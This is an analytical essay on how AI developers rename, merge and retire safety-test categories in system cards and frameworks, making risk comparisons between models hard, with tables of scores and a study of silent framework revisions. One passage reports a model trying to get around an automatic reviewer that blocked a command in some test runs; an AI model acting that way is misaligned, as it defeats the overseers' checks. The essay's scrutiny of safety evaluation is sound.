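Red teaming had helped identify emotional reliance by August 2024, but OpenAI took another fourteen months to publish a test for it. The delay may have been partly technical. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described emotional dependency as important but apparently rare, which made it hard to measure, and said it was asking clinicians for help with its definitions.

Harm to users probably added pressure. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* describes a wrongful-death lawsuit involving a US teenager. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, but it also promised to improve its responses to people showing signs of a mental health crisis. Such lawsuits may have sped up the tests rather than prompted them. OpenAI was already working on benchmarks for emotional distress when it published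 the GPT-5 card on August 7, 2025, nearly three weeks before a teenager's parents filed the best-known case.

The other tests have clearer causes. OpenAI added the sycophancy test after withdrawing a product update, and the tests of communication between agents after the Hugging Face incident. Prompt injection became a practical problem once ChatGPT could read web pages and email. Red teamers had raised versions of some of these concerns earlier, but product problems seem to have done more to make them regular tests.

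These concerns are also more practical to address than the ones that disappeared, because OpenAI can grade a model's answers or actions for flattery or obedience to a hidden instruction, then train the model to do better. Retraining a model would not stop rival companies from racing or an employer from cutting jobs.

Ordinary overreliance remains untested, although a company could measure it. The emotional reliance test measures attachment, so a model could pass it even if users who feel no attachment accept its false answers. Hallucination tests count a model's errors, not whether people notice them. In 2023 OpenAI warned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because people would stop checking. Its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual errors by roughly 60 percent on difficult prompts, which could make the remaining errors easier to miss.

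In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI still advises people who use the model for long coding tasks to supervise its work, but it reports no study of whether they do. OpenAI could study this by giving participants answers containing known errors, counting how many they catch, and repeating the experiment with each new model. Its persuasion tests for GPT-4o show that it can run studies of this size.

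## What a changed list does to comparisons over time

OpenAI built its first content tests partly so that it could compare models more easily, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It has since renamed, merged or replaced many of the categories those tests covered. A critic of such changes could argue as follows:

1. To say whether a risk rose or fell between two models, a reader needs the same quantity measured for both.
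2. When a company revises its list, it usually changes a category's scope, test or consequence, and not only its name.
3. Companies rarely publish scores that link the old category to the new one.
4. So a reader often cannot say whether the risk rose or fell.

This is about right for models released years apart, but too pessimistic for a model and its immediate predecessor, because companies often publish scores for both on the same test.

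### When a reader can do without a common measure

Some changes, such as the growth in models' hacking ability since 2023, are large enough to see without a common test. But content scores often change by only a few points from one model to the next, and a new test can easily change them by more than that.

Even an unchanged test may not measure the risk itself, because the number of harmful answers people receive depends on what they ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to get closer to that number. OpenAI took conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final answer to each, and estimated what share of answers broke its policies. For harassment, the estimate was 0.047 percent, compared with 0.056 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The comparison is reasonably fair because both models answered the same conversations.

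Seven weeks later, OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.5 and got 0.056 percent. This time the conversations came from users of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases, so comparing the three figures could wrongly suggest that the gain had vanished.

### The same name can hide a different test

A company can revise a list by changing only a category's name, as OpenAI did when it renamed "violence" to "gore", but more often the contents change too. A score can also change between two cards when the category keeps its name, as happened with ChatGPT Images 2.0.

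The next table shows scores for one model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, on the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's harder content tests. OpenAI published the November scores when it launched the model, and the other scores in its cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5.

| Category | November 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.990 |
| Violence | 0.930 | 0.855 | 0.800 |
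| Harassment | 0.747 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Hate | 0.839 | 0.841 | 0.808 |

The model's score for resisting prompt injection through connectors also fell, from 0.781 in March to 0.649 in April.

OpenAI notes that figures for older models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly" from those at launch. The failure rate in the first row fell from 16.3 percent to 1.0 percent in seven weeks, which is more than a slight variation.

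All nine content scores for GPT-5.4 Thinking are identical in the March and April cards, but seven of the nine changed for each of the older models, GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI may have revised the tests before March, run only its newest model on the revised version, and left the older models' scores as they were until April. Or it may have updated the older models themselves between the two cards.

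In March, OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement on non-violent illicit behaviour, from 0.923 for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 1.000 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the April figures give GPT-5.2 Thinking a score of 0.993, which would make the improvement almost zero. Two models listed in the same table may therefore have been given different tests.

### Linking an old test to a new one

In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI called its Standard disallowed-content test "relatively saturated", meaning that recent models' scores were too close to perfect to tell the models apart. It planned to stop publishing the test and to report the Production Benchmarks instead, which use long conversations resembling real ones. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) had announced the same plan three weeks earlier, and OpenAI had dropped the old test by November.

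For a few weeks, then, OpenAI published both tests. It ran the same models on each in the GPT-5 card and, two days earlier, in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download. These are the second card's scores for requests involving non-violent illicit behaviour:

| Model | Old test | New test | Failures, old test | Failures, new test | Increase in failures |
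|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.983 | 0.573 | 1.7% | 42.7% | 25 times |
| o4-mini | 0.991 | 0.658 | 0.9% | 34.2% | 38 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.983 | 0.656 | 1.7% | 34.4% | 20 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.000 | 0.692 | 0% | 30.8% | No ratio possible |

GPT-4o scored 0.983 on the old test, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.692 on the new one. Because the tests differ, the apparent rise in failures from about 2 percent to 31 percent does not by itself show that OpenAI's models have become much less safe.

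GPT-4o's score on the new test corrects this. The apparent fall of 0.291 has two parts:

- The change of test lowered GPT-4o's own score by 0.410, from 0.983 to 0.573.
- The change of model raised the score on the new test by 0.119, from 0.573 to 0.692.

So the newer model did better, and the whole of the decline came from the harder test.

The link between the old and new tests shows the direction of the change, but it can't be used to convert other old scores into new ones. If the new test were harder by a constant factor, failures would have risen by the same multiple for every model, but they rose by a factor of 20 for one and 38 for another. The old scores are consistent with a test of about 116 prompts, on which GPT-4o failed two, o4-mini failed one and gpt-oss-120b failed none. One or two failures are too few to calculate a reliable conversion factor. A test is already a poor basis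 for a link by the time a company decides it is saturated, so companies should start running the old and new tests together earlier.

The Production Benchmarks have the same selection problem as the emotional reliance test, because OpenAI built them around its existing models' failures. If some of those failures were GPT-4o's, its score of 0.573 is misleadingly low and the gain of 0.119 is too large. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in one of GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests, where it expected earlier GPT models to score worse because its automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat them.

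### Errors over several links

To compare models that never took the same version of a test, a reader has to go through others that did. For example, GPT-5's thinking model scored 0.946 on violence in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.846 in April 2026. The raw scores show a fall of 0.100. The published tables offer at least two ways to correct it:

| Route | Steps | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
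| Through GPT-5.1 Thinking | −0.016 in November, +0.046 in April | +0.030 |
| Through GPT-5.1 Thinking, then GPT-5.4 Thinking | −0.016 in November, −0.024 in March, +0.015 in April | −0.025 |

Both methods suggest that the raw fall is exaggerated, but they disagree on whether GPT-5.5 is better or worse. Neither result means much, because if the April test had about 65 prompts, as its scores suggest, a score in this range has a standard error of nearly 0.05 from chance alone.

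Random errors partly cancel out. If each link is typically off by 0.05, a chain of four is typically off by about 0.10, not 0.20. Errors in the same direction add up in full, and building each new test from the previous models' failures would produce such errors. Every link would then be biased toward the newer model, so a long chain could show steady progress even if there had been none.

### How statisticians handle new causes of death

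Official statisticians have the same difficulty with causes of death. They sort deaths by the International Classification of Diseases, whose categories and rules change when the World Health Organization revises it. A death that counted as pneumonia under the old rules may count under the new ones as the illness that led to the pneumonia. Without a correction, pneumonia deaths would seem to fall as soon as the new rules took effect.

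To measure the effect, statisticians code the same set of death certificates under both versions of the classification, so any difference in the counts must come from the classification. The comparability ratio for each cause is the number of deaths under the new version divided by the number under the old. If 1,000 deaths count as pneumonia under the old rules and 700 under the new, the ratio is 0.7, and a researcher can multiply older pneumonia counts by 0.7 before comparing them with recent ones.

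An AI company could do almost exactly this when it changes only its policy, its categories or its grader (the model that marks the answers), by grading one set of answers under both the old and new versions. OpenAI came close in the ChatGPT agent card. It had made the grader for a multilingual test stricter, and it estimated that an older model, deep research, would score around 3 percent lower under the new grader. That is a comparability ratio of roughly 0.97, though OpenAI left the older model's scores in the table unadjusted.

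New prompts produce new answers, so they need a different approach. The company would have to run several models on both the old and new tests, including at least one model whose mistakes were not used to write the new prompts, and publish the number of prompts and failures for each run. If it had merged categories, such as harassment and hate, it could also show how many failures in the merged row came from each old category. Publishing these counts would not reveal the prompts.

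The analogy is limited because death certificates cover a whole population, whereas a company picks its prompts. A ratio can make two test scores comparable, but neither score would be an estimate of how much harm occurs.

### How many links companies publish

OpenAI includes older models in most of its tables and has sometimes gone further, so the claim that companies rarely publish linking scores is unfair to it. One example is HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. In April 2026, OpenAI changed how it ran the test, introduced a penalty for long answers, and recomputed the scores of four earlier models.

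GPT-5.4's score without the length penalty was now 55.7, down from 62.6 in March. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4, a gain of nearly three points over the new GPT-5.4 score, but a reader with only the March card would have seen a loss of about four points. OpenAI also published the scores with and without the penalty. GPT-5.1 ranked first of the five models without it and last with it, because its answers were much longer than the others'.

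OpenAI revised several alignment tests nearly three weeks after launching Astra and ran both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the new versions. One test checks whether a model tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has blocked a command. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5 percent of runs on the original version and 7.3 percent on the revised one. Astra never tried on either version, so the revision doesn't change the conclusion that Astra behaved better on this test.

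These links rarely extend back more than one or two models. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" unless they appear in the new table, because its policies, graders and data change. In the same card, it retired two prompt-injection tests as saturated. Their replacement had appeared one card earlier, so GPT-5.6 Sol's results link the old tests to the new one. But on the new test, Astra resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks, in which users themselves try to override the model's instructions, and OpenAI already describes that result as saturated.

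Google's safety tables allow comparisons over a shorter period, because they give each result as a change from an earlier model. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, reports −0.33 percent for image-to-text safety. In that card, Google says that it has improved its automated tests and updated the prompts, and that the results are "not directly comparable" with those in previous Gemini cards. Adding up the changes from several cards would therefore combine results from different versions of the test. Google gave the same warning about capability benchmarks in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*.

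Anthropic changes its tests too. It added harder tests of its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored about 100 percent on the Cybench challenges, given 30 attempts at each. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" in cybersecurity. The newsletter *The Memo* (2026) quotes a similar passage, in which Anthropic adds that internal testing had shown abilities the benchmarks did not capture.

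Anthropic's later cards use other cyber tests. In May 2026, Anthropic listed ExploitBench, CyberGym, OSS-Fuzz and a test of exploits for the Firefox browser. Its July list for Claude Opus 5 included ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, a Firefox test and two new benchmarks, but not CyberGym. Replacing only part of a set at a time is a sensible way to keep some continuity.

The comparison in the Claude Sonnet 5 card is more doubtful. Anthropic updated its set of test conversations about tracking and surveillance and found that Sonnet 5 performed comparably to Sonnet 4.6 overall. That comparison is sound only if Anthropic also tested Sonnet 4.6 on the updated set.

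Outsiders can rarely supply the missing links. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half the cases. In 96.5 percent of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The researchers built a tool that flags differences in setup and score, but it can only use published information, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the Production Benchmarks while the prompts are private.

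### The case for changing the list anyway

One good reason for companies to change their lists is that they discover new risks. A list unchanged since March 2023 would have no row for emotional reliance or for instructions hidden in a web page. This justifies adding rows, but a company can add one without dropping another.

Saturation is a better reason to change a test, because comparable scores are of little use when they are all the same. In the gpt-oss card, all four models scored 0.996 for hate on the old test. On the new one, OpenAI found that GPT-5's main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate, a decline the old test would probably have missed.

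A saturated test can still detect a later decline. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking all scored 1.000 on extremism, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.925. The drop may be noise, since OpenAI says that most of the declines in that table are not statistically significant. But if OpenAI had removed the row after three perfect scores, nobody outside the company would have known to ask about it. An old automatic test takes little effort to run, and a company can print the result in an appendix.

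A fixed list also preserves flawed tests, which can be dropped with little loss. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent scored below o3 on a factual quiz partly because its more thorough research exposed possible errors in the answer key. If OpenAI never corrected the key, models that researched more thoroughly would keep losing marks. Training on the data behind a test can also make the test less useful. The two prompt-injection tests in the GPT-5.4 card came from the same data that OpenAI had used for training, so OpenAI cautioned that they did not show how a model would handle new kinds of attack.

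A company that finds a fault in a test should fix it and run the older models again, as OpenAI did with HealthBench. This costs little if the company still has those models. The defence therefore justifies replacing most of the tests that OpenAI has replaced, but it does not justify failing to run older models on the new tests.

### Changes that add information and changes that lose it

A useful check is whether a reader can still work out the old figure from the new ones.

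| Change | Example | Effect on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Harder test alongside the old one | Standard test and Production Benchmarks, mid-2025 | Adds information while both run |
| New scoring, with older models recomputed | HealthBench, April 2026 | Adds information |
| New category | Emotional reliance, October 2025 | Adds information, but there is no earlier baseline |
| Split, with the number of prompts in each part | None of the splits described above | Adds information, since readers can rebuild the total |
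| Merger without the old rows | Harassment and hate, July 2026 | Loses information |
| Test retired without an overlap | Personal data, by April 2026 | Loses information |
| New test under an old name, without notice | Possibly the content tests of March 2026 | Loses information and misleads |

A merger fails the check because, like an average, it can hide a decline in one of its parts. Removing a test because another covers the same harm can also fail it. In April 2026, OpenAI dropped two tests that combined text with images, one on illicit behaviour and one on planning attacks, because its disallowed-content tests already measured those harms. If those remaining tests use only text, they cannot show whether a model would comply with a request that is harmful only when combined with its image. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.000 on both image tests in March, so the loss is small for now, but if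 a later model would do badly on them, the results will no longer show it.

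## Whether companies announce the changes, and what rules require

A company that merges two categories or retires a test can limit the damage by telling readers. The best evidence on how often companies disclose such changes is about their safety frameworks, because each new version replaces an old one and often comes with an account of what changed.

### Silent changes to safety frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) compares twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It traces 710 commitments, which are statements that a company will, or at least may, follow some practice. The study counts a change to a commitment as material if it goes beyond rewording and alters the scope, the threshold, who acts, how firmly the company commits, what it discloses, or what follows from a result.

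The study compares each material change with the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contain 392 material changes.

| Status | What a reader of the company's account would learn | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | This commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 |
| Partially announced | Something of this kind changed, but not how | 134 |
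| Silent | Nothing about the change | 118 |

The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It has a strict and a lenient form:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

In September 2025, Google DeepMind only partly announced a change to one of its thresholds. The threshold had referred to AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, so readers would know that the levels had changed but would be unlikely to guess that one had become vaguer.

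Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to just under half of all material changes.

Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to be vaguer about weakenings.

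Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ran to more than 14,000 words, but on the strict reading it left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight pairs are too few to show this reliably. The surest way to disclose every change is to publish a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

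Of the study's nine types of commitment, "scope of evaluation" is the closest to risk categories. It covers the capabilities and kinds of risk that a company promises to test. Its strict rate was 46 percent, the lowest of the nine, compared with 72 percent for testing methods and 78 percent for governance. Companies may be more open about which risks they cover than about how they test for them. But the 46 percent comes from only 28 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 30 and 64 percent.

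### How far to trust the rates

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed and doubtful cases. Every check on the results also used Claude models, so no second person has confirmed them. When two of those models judged whether a company had announced a change, their agreement scores with the final codes were only 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

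The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the strict rate to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

None of these rates applies to system cards, which the study excludes. A new framework replaces an existing commitment, whereas a new model's card leaves the old model's card in place. Leaving out a heading may not withdraw any commitment, and companies rarely explain how one card differs from the last. Someone could build a similar measure for cards by listing every changed category and test and checking whether the new card mentions the change, but the result might be much higher or lower than 64 percent.

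### Explanations in frameworks and cards

OpenAI was fairly open about the categories it changed in April 2025. In a box headed "Changes to Tracked Categories in version 2", it gave its reasons for dividing Model Autonomy, demoting nuclear and radiological risks, and removing persuasion. It listed the same decisions in a change log at the end of the framework, and also announced the removal of persuasion in a blog post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

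The box explains the changes to the headings more fully than the changes to what was under them. OpenAI does not mention in the box that its social-engineering tests had belonged to persuasion, or that a model able to copy itself out of the company's systems had counted as Critical under Model Autonomy. Other commitments changed without any mention. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Zhu found that the new version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and that the twelve items in the log do not include this change. The strict silent revision rate for this revision was 57 percent.

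The GPT-6 Astra card also has a change log, but its six entries, dated September 9 to 29, 2026, cover only edits that OpenAI made after publishing the card. One edit corrected Astra's HealthBench results, which a faulty setup had affected, and others added appendices on related products. The log does not list how the headings differ from those in the GPT-5.6 card.

When OpenAI explains a change, it does so in the body of the system card. It has explained why it merged harassment with hate, changed "violence" to "gore", and retired several saturated or overlapping tests. It gave no reason for dropping the personal-data row, and it ended its comparison of accents in voice models without comment. These two unexplained cases are the only ones here in which no other test took over, but these few examples are not a representative sample.

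Google and Anthropic also explain some changes in their cards, such as Google's updates to its safety tests and the saturation of Anthropic's hacking benchmarks. These notes help readers understand why a score may have changed, but not what happened to a missing heading.

### Scores for explaining what is left out

Companies can also explain in their frameworks why they left a risk out from the start. In its summer 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute scored five companies on whether "Exclusions are justified and documented". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received 10 percent, and Meta and xAI received zero.

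SaferAI, the nonprofit that developed the criteria, published a wider assessment that December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10 percent on this criterion. A score of 10 percent means that a company barely acknowledges the point. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

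The low marks may seem harsh on OpenAI, which had published five criteria for tracking a risk. Stelling and colleagues credit it for the criteria but object that it does not explain how the excluded categories fail to meet them. The objection holds for persuasion but less so for nuclear risk, for which OpenAI gave a fairly detailed argument about testing. The scoring also involves a lot of judgement. Cohere, another of the twelve, explicitly rejects nuclear risk and self-replication because it considers research on them immature, and still scored no more than 10 percent.

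The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades safety frameworks as a whole, giving Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. These grades can't be compared with the earlier percentages, since a framework could explain its exclusions badly but do well on everything else. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns.

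### What the EU and the American states require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a set process to look for other risks, and test models in an open-ended way for unexpected behaviour.

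According to Zhu, a signatory must review its framework at least every twelve months. For each update, it must write a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they make a "material modification", which the law does not define, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. A company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

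The California law starts from the size of the harm rather than from a list like the EU's. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving one of several kinds of behaviour. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definition, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both laws require companies to describe the thresholds they use to tell whether a model could pose such a risk, but let them choose those thresholds.

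The legal threshold is much lower than OpenAI's own, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company could therefore have a good reason to leave a risk out of its framework and still have to address it under state law. Most persuasion risks would probably fall below even the legal threshold.

Zhu argues that the EU and California both require the wrong thing. A justification only explains why a framework changed, and a company can satisfy a duty to describe "how" it changed with one general line about a whole group of commitments. Companies only partially announced a third of the material changes in the study this way. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

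These revision duties apply to frameworks, but most of the categories in a system card are not in the company's framework. OpenAI could merge harassment with hate without changing its framework, so these rules would not require it to justify the merge.

### Whether a legal list keeps categories steady

Anthropic's recent documents suggest that a legal list of risks can lead a company to add a risk category. In 2025, Anthropic left persuasion out of its Responsible Scaling Policy because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". In March 2026, it added risk tiers for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written with the new rules in mind. The four categories in that document match the EU's. The Responsible Scaling Policy still had no threshold for cyberattacks that April, according to the Future of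 Life Institute.

The categories' names have changed less than their contents. Anthropic revised the tiers in all four categories in March, two of the thresholds in June, and one of those two again in July. It has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of the document, so Zhu could not check the changelog against them.

OpenAI also brought back the CBRN heading, without a nuclear or radiological threshold, in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026 alongside its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). A legal list will probably preserve the headings, at least in documents written for regulators, but companies may not keep running the same tests under them.

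A legal list of risks can draw attention away from those it omits. The four EU risks do not include bias, privacy or emotional reliance on a chatbot. A company with limited staff will naturally test first for the risks the law names, and one employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only when they serve the business or satisfy a regulation. A binding list written in 2023 would almost certainly have left out emotional reliance.

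The EU's requirement to look for other risks is meant to prevent this, but companies have made few commitments to look for them. Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on identifying previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10 percent. OpenAI committed to more in 2023, when its framework promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories and admitted that the existing ones were "almost certainly not exhaustive".

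Experts can also overlook a risk that is already common. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,863 risks from model cards on Hugging Face with researchers' lists and reports of real incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but developers and researchers both gave them too little attention. The EU list does fairly well here because it includes harmful manipulation, but the finding is still a good reason to check any fixed list against actual incidents every year or so.

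### What each remedy would have saved for persuasion

OpenAI's removal of persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025 is a useful case for judging possible remedies, because readers lost a lot of information even though OpenAI announced the change openly. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had said it would indicate the risk level in each tracked category before and after safeguards. It stopped publishing those ratings for persuasion, along with its tests of persuasive ability.

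**A crosswalk in every card.** OpenAI could have included a table like this one in its next card:

| Part of the old category | Place after April 2025 |
|---|---|
| High and Critical thresholds | None |
| Tests of persuasive ability | None in the framework |
| Social-engineering tests | None; social engineering is mentioned as a skill under Long-range Autonomy |
| Deception tests | Closest match is Undermining Safeguards, a Research Category |
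| Rules against political manipulation | Model Spec, usage policies and investigations of misuse |

An informed employee could have written this crosswalk in perhaps an hour. It would have shown immediately that OpenAI had kept the rules but dropped the measurements, which is hard to see from OpenAI's box. But a crosswalk only records what happened to a test, so it would not have produced another persuasion score.

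Running the old and new tests together once works well when one test replaces another, because it supplies the figures for something like the comparability ratio that statisticians use for causes of death. Persuasion had no new test to pair with the old one, so the rule would also have to require a final run on one more model when a company retires a test without replacing it. For persuasion, that would have given readers one later score from the same test and some idea of whether the ability was still growing when OpenAI stopped reporting it. A final run of the games between AI models would have been cheap but not very informative. The tests with human participants would have been more useful, though more expensive.

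Companies could also label each test with a category from a list that none of them controls. The MIT AI Risk Repository is an obvious candidate, since it sorts 967 risks from 43 frameworks into seven broad domains. In a table of tests by category, the persuasion row would have lost OpenAI's entry in April 2025 and gained Google DeepMind's that September.

It is hard to decide which category a test belongs in. Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the repository's risks into the seven domains, and it matched the human coding 83 percent of the time. Many of the mismatches were defensible because the domains overlap. Persuasion could go under misinformation or under "malicious actors and misuse". The second presumably also covers weapons and cyberattacks, so OpenAI's entry there would still have looked filled after it removed persuasion. The labels would need to use the repository's finer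 subcategories, allow more than one per test, and include the repository's version, because its maintainers keep updating it.

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would have added very little about the removal of persuasion, which was already in OpenAI's change log, but it would have forced OpenAI to list smaller losses, such as the social-engineering tests. Zhu recognises that a company could technically comply by publishing a redline that buries the important edits among trivial ones. Redlines would also work badly for system cards, because a company largely rewrites the card for each model and nearly every line would be marked.

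The crosswalk is the best place for system cards to start, because it costs almost nothing and covers the categories that no framework or law mentions. The final run costs more, but it is worth doing when a company drops a whole category, because it is the only one of the four measures that would have produced new evidence about persuasion.

None of the four would have made OpenAI continue testing. The EU's list comes closer, because a signatory has to assess harmful manipulation whether or not it thinks the risk belongs in its own framework. But the company is largely free to choose the test, and a game between two chatbots would be much cheaper than a study of several thousand voters.
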